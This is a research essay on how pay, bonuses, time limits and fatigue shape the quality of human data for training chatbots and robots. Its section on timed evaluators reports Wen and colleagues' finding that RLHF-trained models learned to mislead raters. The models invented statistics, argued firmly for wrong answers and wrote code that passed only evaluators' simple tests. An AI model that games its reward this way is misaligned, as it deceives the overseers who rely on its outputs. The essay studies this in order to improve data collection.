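Changing the pay scheme often changes how much people earn as well as what they are paid for. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues tried to keep hourly earnings the same and vary only the basis of pay. Workers on Mechanical Turk were given graphs of a star's brightness and drew boxes around dips that might mean a planet was passing in front of it. The researchers added artificial dips to some graphs so they could check the answers, but pay did not depend on accuracy.

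In a pilot, the researchers set rates at which a person who worked like the unpaid volunteers on the astronomy site Planet Hunters would have earned $4.80 an hour. Workers paid per box drew so many boxes that they averaged $10.99 an hour, while those paid per graph sped up and averaged $8.06. The researchers then cut both piece rates and repeated the experiment with 356 new workers, whom they randomly assigned to the pay schemes.

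| Basis of pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that marked a real dip | Real dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per box | $4.80 | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Each group did more of what it was paid for. Workers paid per box drew about 40 percent more boxes than those paid per minute, and more of them were wrong, a difference that was statistically significant at every level of difficulty. Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips, especially on the hardest graphs. Workers paid per minute were the slowest and most accurate, but they were also inactive for 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent in the other groups.

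The researchers limited the most obvious abuses by requiring workers to spend at least five seconds on each graph, allowing no more than eight boxes per graph, and ending the session after three minutes without activity. The differences in the table appeared despite these limits, and they don't have to come from cheating. Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that workers paid per box might subconsciously "see" more planets where the graph was ambiguous. An auditor looking for dishonest workers would miss that sort of error.

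The pay scheme also affected how much data each person supplied. Workers could stop when they liked, and the median session lasted 9 minutes for those paid per box but 18 minutes for those paid by the minute. Workers paid per graph completed the most graphs, about 61 each, so a data set from this group would have been the largest, with the largest share of missed dips.

### When more money improves the work

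Mao and colleagues summarize experiments that Mason and Watts reported in 2009. In these experiments, paying more per task led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Workers on higher pay also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the rest. Workers did put in more effort under a quota, which paid only when they finished a whole bundle of tasks, than under a piece rate for each task.

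*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that money can improve quality, and its experiments help explain the disagreement. The researchers offered 50 cents for correcting the spelling in an article of 500 to 700 words, into which they had inserted 20 typos. The 1,000 workers learned which terms applied to them only after accepting the job, so the better terms could not attract better workers.

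A $1 bonus for finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found raised the average number of typos found by 1.3. Giving everyone an extra $1 without conditions had the same effect, but the researchers paid $1.50 per worker that way, compared with 97 cents with the conditional bonus.

Flat pay can make people more careful, even though it seems unconditional. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers on Mechanical Turk don't see it as fully unconditional, because a client can reject their work and refuse to pay. To test this, they told some workers that they would get the base pay if they found a single typo. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it.

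The researchers describe what a worker expects to gain from producing work of quality q as

U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment. Suppose a second reading of the article raises a worker's estimated chance of getting the base pay from 80 to 90 percent. The second reading is then worth 5 cents if the base pay is 50 cents, and 15 cents if it is $1.50. A raise can therefore improve quality even with no conditions attached, as long as workers believe that careless work may go unpaid. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such improvement because their instructions had already given workers an idea of how good the work had to be.

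Details of the bonus mattered too:

- A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across the range the researchers tested, each additional dollar went with 1.4 more typos found.
- Thresholds of 25 and 75 percent led to similar gains, although the first fell just short of statistical significance. A threshold of 100 percent produced no significant gain, perhaps because some people gave up.
- Workers who had to find "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25 percent of what others found. With 20 typos in the article, the two targets are almost the same.

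Bonuses also failed to improve the work on some tasks. Ho and colleagues asked 400 people to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. A $1 bonus made no measurable difference at any of three thresholds, even though workers without one got only 75.4 percent of the words right. People who spent longer on the recordings did no better, whereas proofreaders found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent. The researchers conclude that bonuses help only if extra effort improves the result, and recommend that clients check this with a small trial at flat pay.

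By that standard, a bonus might well reduce spills when operators pour coffee by teleoperation, since a person can usually pour more slowly. It would help less when the robot's hand blocks the operator's view of the object.

Changes in pay may matter as much as its level. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that the size of a bonus had no effect by itself, but people who did two similar tasks in a row worked harder on the second if the bonus rose and less hard if it fell. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, so everyone may already have been trying hard. If the result also holds for hourly rates, the Bengaluru shopkeepers whose pay fell from 300 rupees to 200 would put in less effort than people who had earned 200 from the start.

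### Paying for agreement and for following rules

Many ratings have no known right answer, so a company that wants to reward quality needs a substitute, such as agreement with other workers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentives. The most accurate workers were those whose pay depended on predicting how others would answer the same questions.

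The approach has a drawback for training data. If most raters prefer long answers, a rater paid this way earns more by choosing the long answer too, whatever their own opinion. The scheme would reduce random errors, which average out anyway, but strengthen the shared preference, which a reward model can then amplify.

Clear instructions can improve annotators' accuracy more than a bonus does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) reports an experiment in which 307 people each judged from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a wheelchair user could get in. The researchers randomly divided them into six groups, combining three kinds of instructions with two kinds of pay. The first kind of instructions gave precise rules, such as that a doorstep could be no higher than 2 centimetres and that a ramp must have a handrail. The second gave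 a less detailed version, and the third said only that wheelchair users had to be able to enter without another person's help. Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Participants with precise rules got 85.6 percent of the photographs right, compared with 76.8 percent for those with incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those with the general statement. The bonus made a much smaller difference, raising average accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 percent, and its effect was statistically significant only among people with precise rules, who reached 86.7 percent with it. The bonus also slowed people down, from 2.47 seconds per photograph to 3.14, so a company paying by the hour would pay for the extra time as well as the bonus.

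The comparison favors the rules because one of the researchers used them to decide the right answers. Participants who judged that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail were counted wrong under a rule that only some of them had seen. Some of the gap of almost 11 points therefore measures agreement with the rules rather than better judgment. The result is still of some use to an AI developer, who also wants workers to follow the developer's definition.

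It's also unclear how large the bonus was relative to base pay. Laux and colleagues describe the £4.50 base pay as the fee for the whole session, but it was listed as an hourly rate in the participants' instructions. The session took less than five minutes on average, so if the rate was hourly, the bonus would have been more than eight times the base pay for the session.

### A bonus for varied commands

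In these experiments, workers labeled or corrected things rather than demonstrating them, and the researchers measured the work but did not train a model on it. *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting closer to robotics, in which a system built at Meta controlled a character in a simulated world of blocks. Online workers typed commands, such as to build or destroy something, and marked the ones that the character misunderstood. Other workers wrote down what those commands meant, and the researchers used the results to retrain the part of the system that interprets language.

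The researchers wanted many varied commands, so they scored workers on how many commands they typed and how much those commands differed from one another and from everything earlier workers had typed. At first, workers saw their score only as a red, yellow or green light. Later the researchers lowered the base pay and added a bonus that rose with the score. The share of workers who reached green rose from about two thirds to nearly all. Average pay per session increased, but the number of misunderstood commands per dollar also rose, by about 13 percent.

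The study compared the periods before and after the bonus began, without randomization, and a recording fault had erased half of the scores from the earlier period. The score also measured variety by counting changed words, so a worker could raise it by rephrasing a command without asking for anything new. Earlier changes to the software had a larger effect than the bonus. When the researchers added messages showing what the character was doing and required workers to say whether each command had succeeded, the number of misunderstood commands per dollar more than doubled.

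The language system improved over many rounds of retraining. Sun and colleagues did not train separate versions on commands from before and after the bonus, so it is unknown how much the bonus contributed.

### Candy, interest and a leaderboard

RoboCrowd, by Mirchandani and colleagues, is unusual in studying how rewards affect both the people operating a robot and the robot trained on their demonstrations. Over two weeks, 231 people operated ALOHA robot arms in a university café and recorded 817 sessions. Instead of money, the researchers offered candy that visitors could keep if they retrieved it with the robot, tasks of varying interest, and a leaderboard.

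On the first day, the researchers tested the effect of candy. Visitors could pick up either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll from a bin, two tasks of about equal difficulty. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81 percent preferred the Hi-Chew. Visitors spent twice as much time on the Hi-Chew task as on the Tootsie Roll task. They spent just over half of their time on neither, trying things of their own instead, such as unwrapping the candy with the robot's grippers.

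To test the effect of making a task more interesting, the researchers offered the same candy in two ways. Visitors could take a Hi-Chew from an open bin, or they could unzip a plastic bag, take one out and close it again. They spent more than four times as long on the bag. The researchers take this as a sign that people enjoy a challenge. That is plausible, but opening and closing a bag also takes longer than reaching into a bin. Counting how often visitors chose each task would make the comparison more convincing.

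Visitors who looked at the leaderboard recorded significantly more demonstrations than those who didn't, and the average quality was somewhat higher. But visitors chose whether to look, so the leaderboard may not have caused the difference. Keen and skillful people may have been more curious about their rank. Visitors could also easily inflate their points, because they reported their own successes and got 10 points for an easy task and 20 for a hard one. The quality ratings did not depend on these reports, since the researchers assigned them by hand.

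The researchers then trained policies in three ways. The first used only demonstrations by experts, the second mixed in the visitors' demonstrations, and the third began with the mixture and finished with the experts' demonstrations alone. They tested each policy 40 times per task.

| Task | Experts only | Mixed | Mixed, then experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew beside the Tootsie Rolls | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
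| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew beside the closed bag | 20.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Fill a cup from a jelly bean dispenser | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take a Hi-Chew from the closed bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

The first four rows are success rates in percent. The last two are scores out of 100 for partial completion, because no policy completed the whole task. Simply mixing in the visitors' data made the policy worse than the expert-only policy on four of the six tasks. Finishing the training with expert data made it better on four, although some of the differences are tiny. For the first Hi-Chew task, the improvement from 37.5 to 42.5 percent comes from two more successes in 40 attempts. On the jelly bean task, where the visitors' behavior varied most, neither method matched the expert-only policy.

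Some trained policies picked up several candies at once, as visitors had done in their demonstrations. This was a better result for the visitor, but the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the robot brought back exactly one. These demonstrations stayed in the training mixture because it included task-related data of any quality. We can trace this habit from the visitors to the robot, but we can't be sure that the candy reward caused it, because no group of visitors worked without the reward and a beginner can easily grab two candies by accident.

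The visitors often missed a candy and tried again, whereas the experts' demonstrations contained no second attempts. Policies trained on the visitors' demonstrations sometimes recovered from a failed grasp in the same way. So the fumble in the sock example can be worth copying if the demonstration also shows how to recover from it.

### Whether pay erodes motivation

Most of the evidence so far concerns which pay scheme to choose, but Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, object to relying so heavily on pay. They argue that external rewards gradually replace people's own reasons for doing something well, so workers begin to look for the quickest way to get paid, including handing the task to a chatbot. The company then offers more money and tightens control, which further weakens workers' interest. Breaking work into tiny, repetitive pieces also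 weakens their interest, because they lose sight of its purpose.

A 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw offers psychological evidence that expecting a reward can reduce interest in an activity. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got none. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had expected one spent less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behavior, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason. Another is that a reward takes away the feeling of having chosen the activity.

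Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and other sites where people contribute valuable text without pay. They consider such data better partly because it is more natural, since it shows how people behave when no employer has set the terms. Zeus's slow bed-making for the camera is an example of the unnatural behavior they want to avoid.

Economists have long disputed the general claim that money may reduce output, and Lazear wrote that the Safelite data "unambiguously refuted" it. That is too strong as an answer to Santy and colleagues, because their concern is quality and because Safelite's workers were already installing windshields for a wage, not as a hobby.

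A more useful reply comes from Laux and colleagues, who note that reviews of many experiments consistently find that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work, and differ only on interesting work. People who label photographs of doorways have little enjoyment to lose, and the same is surely true of people who pour a cup of coffee hundreds of times. The objection is stronger for someone like Katya, who wrote questions and model answers for a chatbot, because that work depends on judgment and a professional may take pride in it.

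The experiments with bonuses also count against a simple version of the argument. Performance pay improved proofreading, and the workers in Sun and colleagues' study said that the bonus made the task clearer and more enjoyable. But these experiments all used short sessions, while Santy and colleagues describe a decline over months or years. To test their claim, researchers would need to follow the same paid demonstrators for that long under different pay schemes and compare their work.

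Very small bonuses may be worse than none. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough payment per correct answer scored higher than those offered no bonus, but students offered a very small payment scored lower.

Unpaid work has produced mixed results too. In the planet search, volunteers found 51.8 percent of the dips, slightly more than any paid group, but their boxes were less accurate than those of workers paid by the minute. The comparison is rough because the volunteers used a somewhat different version of the task. The café visitors in RoboCrowd spent 36 percent of their time playing, and the tasks that attracted them were not necessarily those for which developers most need data.

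As an alternative, Santy and colleagues propose games that people would play anyway and that record useful behavior. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, thousands of players labeled millions of images by guessing which words a partner would use. But the researchers know of no game that has supplied machine-learning data over a long period, and they acknowledge that designing one is difficult.

They also think contributors should share in the value of their data, and suggest rewarding them afterward without announcing it in advance, so that money does not become the reason for taking part. That could suit a player who has another income, but a person who films chores to pay the rent needs to know the rate before starting.

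## Time pressure, pace and fatigue

Piece rates reward hurrying, but workers can still slow down and accept lower earnings. Many AI training jobs leave them less choice, because a timer ends the task, a manager expects a certain number of items by evening, or workers repeat the same movement for so many hours that anyone would tire.

### Where haste comes from

A time limit per item affects only tasks that would otherwise take longer, so mistakes concentrate in the long and difficult ones. A daily quota sets only the total number of items, so workers can spend twenty minutes on a hard one if they hurry through some easy ones. They hurry most when they have fallen behind.

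A piece rate rewards every minute saved, on easy and hard items alike, and this incentive doesn't stop after a set amount of work. Fatigue builds up over a shift without workers choosing it, and it can reduce the quality of their work on easy items as well as hard ones. The table lists the distortion to expect from each.

| Source | Items most affected | Likely effect on ratings | Likely effect on demonstrations |
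|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit per item | Long or difficult ones | Raters go by what they can see quickly, such as length and tone | Writers simplify hard answers, and robot operators rush or abandon long tasks |
| Daily quota | Those done while behind schedule | The same person is careful at some times and careless at others | Workers favor whatever is quickest to record |
| Piece rate | All, especially where checks are weak | Verdicts are quicker throughout | Movements are faster and rougher |
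| Fatigue | Those late in the shift | Lapses increase, and raters repeat the same answer | Movements become less precise and less varied |

A quota set in hours can instead give people a reason to fill time rather than hurry. Micro1, for example, expects ten hours of video a week from the people who film their chores.

Time limits are the most likely of the four to produce a systematic error, because every rater runs short of time on the same long items. Fatigue is easier to deal with if the recordings are time-stamped, because a developer can look for a decline over the day and drop the last hours.

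The harm a time limit does also depends on the task. Extra time helped Ho and colleagues' proofreaders but not their transcribers, and fact-checking is much more like proofreading than transcription.

### What US data workers report

The Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. According to their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 69 percent had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks. More than half of these workers felt the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 percent said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task for this reason, and 33 percent did so every week.

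An estimated time can also limit pay. A worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a ten-minute check would pay $7 an hour.

On some Outlier projects, a task expired when the time ran out and the worker earned nothing for it. A former Outlier worker had two hours to get a model to misbehave and was not paid if the attempt failed. A worker with ten minutes left on such a task has a strong reason to submit a doubtful case as a success.

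If careful raters skip the tasks they can't do properly in the time allowed, those tasks may go to the people most willing to skim. The time limit would then affect who does these tasks, as well as making each person hurry.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are. The organizers tested the questions on members of a union that campaigns for better conditions, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Respondents judged for themselves whether they had enough time, and nobody compared the ratings they produced with and without a time limit.

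The interviews are better evidence of what the rules were, since workers know whether a task expired and whether they got paid. An independent account in *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) matches the interviews. After a career in government, Salomons did AI training work that included matching images and reviewing a model's output. If Salomons exceeded the expected time, the software closed the task and gave it to someone else. Salomons types fast and uses keyboard shortcuts, but still had to rush.

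### Google's contracted raters

In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted an investigation by Varsha Bansal. Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's chatbot Gemini and its AI search summaries. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another started with 30 minutes per task, but after six months the limit fell to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more.

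Halving a task's time limit can cut the time left for checking by more than half. Suppose a task contains two 500-word responses and the rater reads 250 words a minute. Reading takes four minutes whatever the limit, so reducing the limit from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the time left for checking from 26 minutes to 11. A ten-minute limit would leave six.

Instructions could also change quickly. Managers first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in the fall of 2024, not to worry about time. Within days they asked why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Her work included entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

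In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. Raters had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A rater who knows no astrophysics might judge an answer fairly well after an hour of reading, but not in 15 minutes. The time limit therefore does more harm when raters can't skip unfamiliar questions.

GlobalLogic wanted accuracy as well as speed. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that the company expected its content moderators to be 97 percent accurate and told one team of raters that their workload would increase after layoffs. Raters under pressure to be both fast and accurate have to save time where mistakes are least likely to be noticed.

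Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would not enter Gemini through a reward model. They could still influence it indirectly if Google chose between versions partly by their ratings. One GlobalLogic worker described choosing the better of two responses. Developers also collect data for reward models this way, but the format alone is not enough to determine how Google used the answers.

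### An experiment with timed evaluators

The closest experimental evidence on how quick checks affect trained models comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. This required tasks with known answers that were hard for people to check.

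In the first task, reading comprehension, the model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The second task was programming, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 per problem on average. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned them on good examples and then trained them by trial and error to earn a reward.

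They tried three rewards:

- For reading, they fitted a reward model to the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit.
- Also for reading, they fitted another to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that such visitors may spend only about a minute on a comparison.
- For programming, they gave the full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

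The programming rule imitated a human check well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the evaluators, where 1 means perfect agreement, and two evaluators had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators, so the rule predicted human approval better than correctness did.

The researchers then had people judge the model's output on 250 questions from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. The researchers had already dismissed applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

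The table shows the results. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before → after | Wrong answers approved before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
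| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. With each reward, the error rate rose for at least 71 percent of evaluators, so the increase was not limited to a few gullible people.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. In one case, evaluators caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but missed the mistake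 in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8 percent.

Low pay is an unlikely explanation for the mistakes. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes, so they earned roughly $30 to $60 an hour. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes.

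A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, the readers could get through about a fifth of it in three minutes, and for the rest they had to rely on the model's argument and quotations.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from haste. The limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose verdicts trained them. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points even when the reward came from untimed verdicts. Giving raters more time during training may therefore not be enough, since people without a timer also make mistakes and a reward model imitates their judgments imperfectly.

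When the researchers rewarded models only for being correct, the models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators much less, which showed that an imperfect reward was the cause. To test the effect of haste itself, a developer would have the same raters judge the same answers with three minutes and with thirty, train a model on each set of ratings, and compare the models.

### How a quick check makes persuasion pay

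Wen and colleagues' results suggest a mechanism that would apply to hurried raters. Suppose that a model answers a share q of questions correctly, and that raters approve every correct answer. They also approve a wrong answer with probability m. The overall approval rate is then

A = q + (1 − q)m

The model can raise approval, A, by being right more often, which increases q, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases m. A small increase in q raises A by 1 − m times that increase, and a small increase in m raises A by 1 − q times that increase. A small increase in m therefore raises A more than an equal increase in q whenever m is greater than q.

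If a model is right half the time, and careful raters approve all of its correct answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 55 percent. Raising the share of correct answers by ten percentage points would bring the approval rate to 64 percent, while making wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 20 percent of them would bring it only to 60. If hurried raters approve 60 percent of wrong answers, the approval rate starts at 80 percent. The same ten-point gain in correctness then brings it to 84 percent, and the same gain in persuasiveness brings it to 85.

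That calculation treats the two improvements as equally easy, but persuasion is often easier to learn. Training by trial and error works in steps:

1. The model produces several answers to the same question.
2. The reward model scores each of them, using whatever features predicted the raters' approval.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Training can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. If the model solves a problem only once in 200 attempts, most rounds contain no correct answer. Nearly every round contains some wrong answers that sound better than others, perhaps because they include a quotation or are internally consistent. The model can learn to sound better on every question, whereas learning the right answer to one question may not help with the next.

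The programming reward shows how this happens even when no rater is fooled by style. A program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on very large numbers can pass the two simple tests and get the same reward as a perfect one, so fixing its remaining bugs doesn't increase the reward. A real rater with time to write ten tests would still reward some of those fixes.

### Length and confidence

Length and a confident tone probably help an answer pass a quick check. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people can approve of flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking and colleagues) or are verbose (Kabir and colleagues). They also cite Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and found that its answers became longer and worse.

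Visitors to Stack Exchange can take as long as they like before voting, so a preference for longer answers can arise without time pressure. A time limit could strengthen that preference, because a long answer looks thorough to someone who hasn't checked it. But it could also weaken it, since a rater with five minutes for two essays may prefer the shorter one. It is safer to predict that time pressure makes raters favor confident answers, because a firm statement takes no longer to read than a hedged one, and a rater who has no time to check has little else to judge by.

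### Robots copy the tempo

Robots learn the pace of their demonstrators directly. A computer records the operator's movements at fixed intervals, for example 20 times a second. If the hand moves at 10 centimetres a second, it covers 5 millimetres between recordings. Behavior cloning then trains the policy to move 5 millimetres at each step. When the robot carries out 20 steps a second, it also moves at 10 centimetres a second.

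Most demonstrations are slow. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with more than 100 hours of practice could not steer a robot as fluently as they used their own hands. Operators often cannot see around the robot's arm, and they cannot feel what it touches. The robot's body differs from theirs, and the equipment responds with a delay. Robotics researchers commonly speed up their demonstration videos two to ten times to make the movements look fluent.

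Operators may also overcorrect. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that people who can't feel objects or judge depth move slowly and overshoot, and that the robot then learns to move the same way. Rudin gives no measurements and runs Flexion, which develops a simulation-based alternative to teleoperation. The claim about slowness fits what Guo and colleagues observed, but the claim about overcorrection needs better evidence.

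We can't infer much about how demonstrators were paid from a slow robot. They may have been on an hourly wage with no reason to hurry, or on a piece rate and working as fast as the equipment allowed. Instructions to move slowly for the camera would also make the robot slow.

### Speeding up the policy

Developers can remove some of this slowness after the demonstrators have finished. They can run the policy's steps at shorter intervals, but the robot then has more momentum, follows its path less accurately, and ends up in positions that were not in the training data. Some parts of a task also need to be slow.

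*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the demonstrations at their original speed and changed how the robot carries out what it learned. The system slows down for delicate movements, such as closing the gripper, and speeds up in between. It also uses a more precise motor controller and keeps each new plan consistent with the last. The policy learns the positions the robot reached during a demonstration, because these can differ from the ones the operator commanded.

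In simulation, the robot lifted a cube four times as fast as the demonstrators and never failed. It moved a can 3.2 times as fast, with a success rate of 92 percent, compared with 97 percent at normal speed. Fitting a square nut over a rod needs more precision, and the robot did it only 1.2 times as fast, with a success rate of 86 percent, compared with 83 percent at normal speed. When the researchers ran the ordinary policy faster, its success rate with the nut fell to 55 percent.

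On real robots, SAIL was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations on seven tasks, but its success rate ranged from 30 percent for folding cloth to 100 percent for a baking task. It was fastest at wiping a board, where it succeeded in seven of ten attempts, while an ordinary policy that the researchers had simply sped up succeeded in nine. The researchers did not test the real robots at normal speed, so it is unclear how many failures the higher speed caused.

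DemoSpeedup changes the training data instead. Guo and colleagues first train a policy on the original demonstrations and have it propose many possible actions for each moment. They then measure how much these vary, using entropy, which is

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the estimated probability of each proposed action, and the sum is over all proposed actions. Entropy rises as the proposals differ more. People can move a hand through empty air in many ways, but they have to grasp a chopstick in much the same way each time. The researchers therefore treat low entropy as a sign that a movement needs precision. They shorten the low-entropy parts of the demonstration slightly and the rest more, then train a new policy on the result.

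Across eleven simulated tasks, policies of a common type called ACT succeeded 70 percent of the time at normal speed and 74 percent after this treatment, which made them about twice as fast. Running the original policies at double speed reduced their success rate to 62 percent. (These averages come from the results for each task. The paper gives 77, 82 and 69 percent, apparently because it divides the totals for eleven tasks by ten.)

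Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task. The table shows successful attempts and average times for ACT and for another common type of policy, the diffusion policy.

| Task | ACT, original | ACT, accelerated | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a cup | 16 of 30, 19.5 s | 24 of 30, 8.3 s | 15 of 30, 15.7 s | 23 of 30, 7.5 s |
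| Sort bottles | 29 of 40, 56.8 s | 31 of 40, 20.4 s | 32 of 40, 39.3 s | 38 of 40, 18.3 s |
| Detach a toy bomb's wire | 7 of 27, 42.1 s | 6 of 27, 26.3 s | 6 of 27, 35.7 s | 11 of 27, 19.2 s |
| Put away kitchenware | 6 of 33, 66.3 s | 7 of 33, 27.3 s | 19 of 33, 61.1 s | 17 of 33, 39.2 s |
| Scan bags on a conveyor | 18 of 30, 13.1 s | 21 of 30, 6.6 s | 28 of 30, 13.4 s | 25 of 30, 6.2 s |
| The same, with the belt twice as fast | 2 of 30, 12.7 s | 16 of 30, 6.3 s | 7 of 30, 13.0 s | 27 of 30, 6.0 s |

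The accelerated policies took about one to two thirds of the original time. They succeeded less often in only three of the twelve comparisons, by at most three attempts each. On the faster conveyor, the original policies mostly failed because they had learned to move too slowly for it.

Slow demonstrations may also make a policy less accurate. Guo and colleagues suggest that a slow recording splits a task into more steps, which gives small errors more chances to accumulate. They also suggest that each step contains so little movement that the policy has trouble learning from it. If they are right, speeding up the demonstrations would recover some of the lost accuracy as well as save time.

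Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a company should not pay operators to hurry. In a simulated task of passing a cube from one arm to the other, they sped up whole demonstrations evenly by a factor of three. The resulting ACT policy succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for an equally fast policy that had kept more of the slow movement where precision mattered. A hurried operator would probably rush the grasp too, and might fumble it. Recording careful demonstrations and speeding them up afterward seems better, although the study did not compare these with demonstrations by people who were actually rushing.

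Speeding up a recording shortens the operator's hesitations but leaves some other signs of difficulty. If the hand moved well past the cup and came back, the faster version will probably show the same movement.

### Repetition at the training centers

People who demonstrate tasks for robots repeat the same movements far more often than people do in daily life. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) cites a count by Rest of World of more than 40 state-funded training centers in China, about two dozen of them fully operational. At a Shanghai company, young workers wearing virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons fold clothes, stack blocks or open and close a microwave door hundreds of times. One, a 20-year-old student, called the job fine but "a bit boring". At a large center in Beijing, hundreds of people teach robots 16 tasks,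 including work on car assembly lines and care for the elderly.

The work can be more varied, however. Sixth Tone's *Inside China’s Robot Training Factory* describes a site in Shanghai where operators guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks. Neither report gives the length of a shift. In the United States, Flores can spend eight hours a day pouring coffee at Encord. Bitter (2026) reported in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* that people who train AI for Uber and Google also complain of long hours.

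Repetition could make demonstrations smoother and faster as operators practice, especially in their first days, but less precise as they tire toward the end of a shift. Operators may also settle into the one way of doing a task that takes the least thought. That would make the data more consistent, which helped the egg-serving robot in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, but the policy would learn less about what to do when something goes wrong.

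None of these reports compares recordings from the start and end of a shift or evaluates a policy trained on them. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, question writers did not take more shortcuts as they went on, but they worked for at most about two hours.

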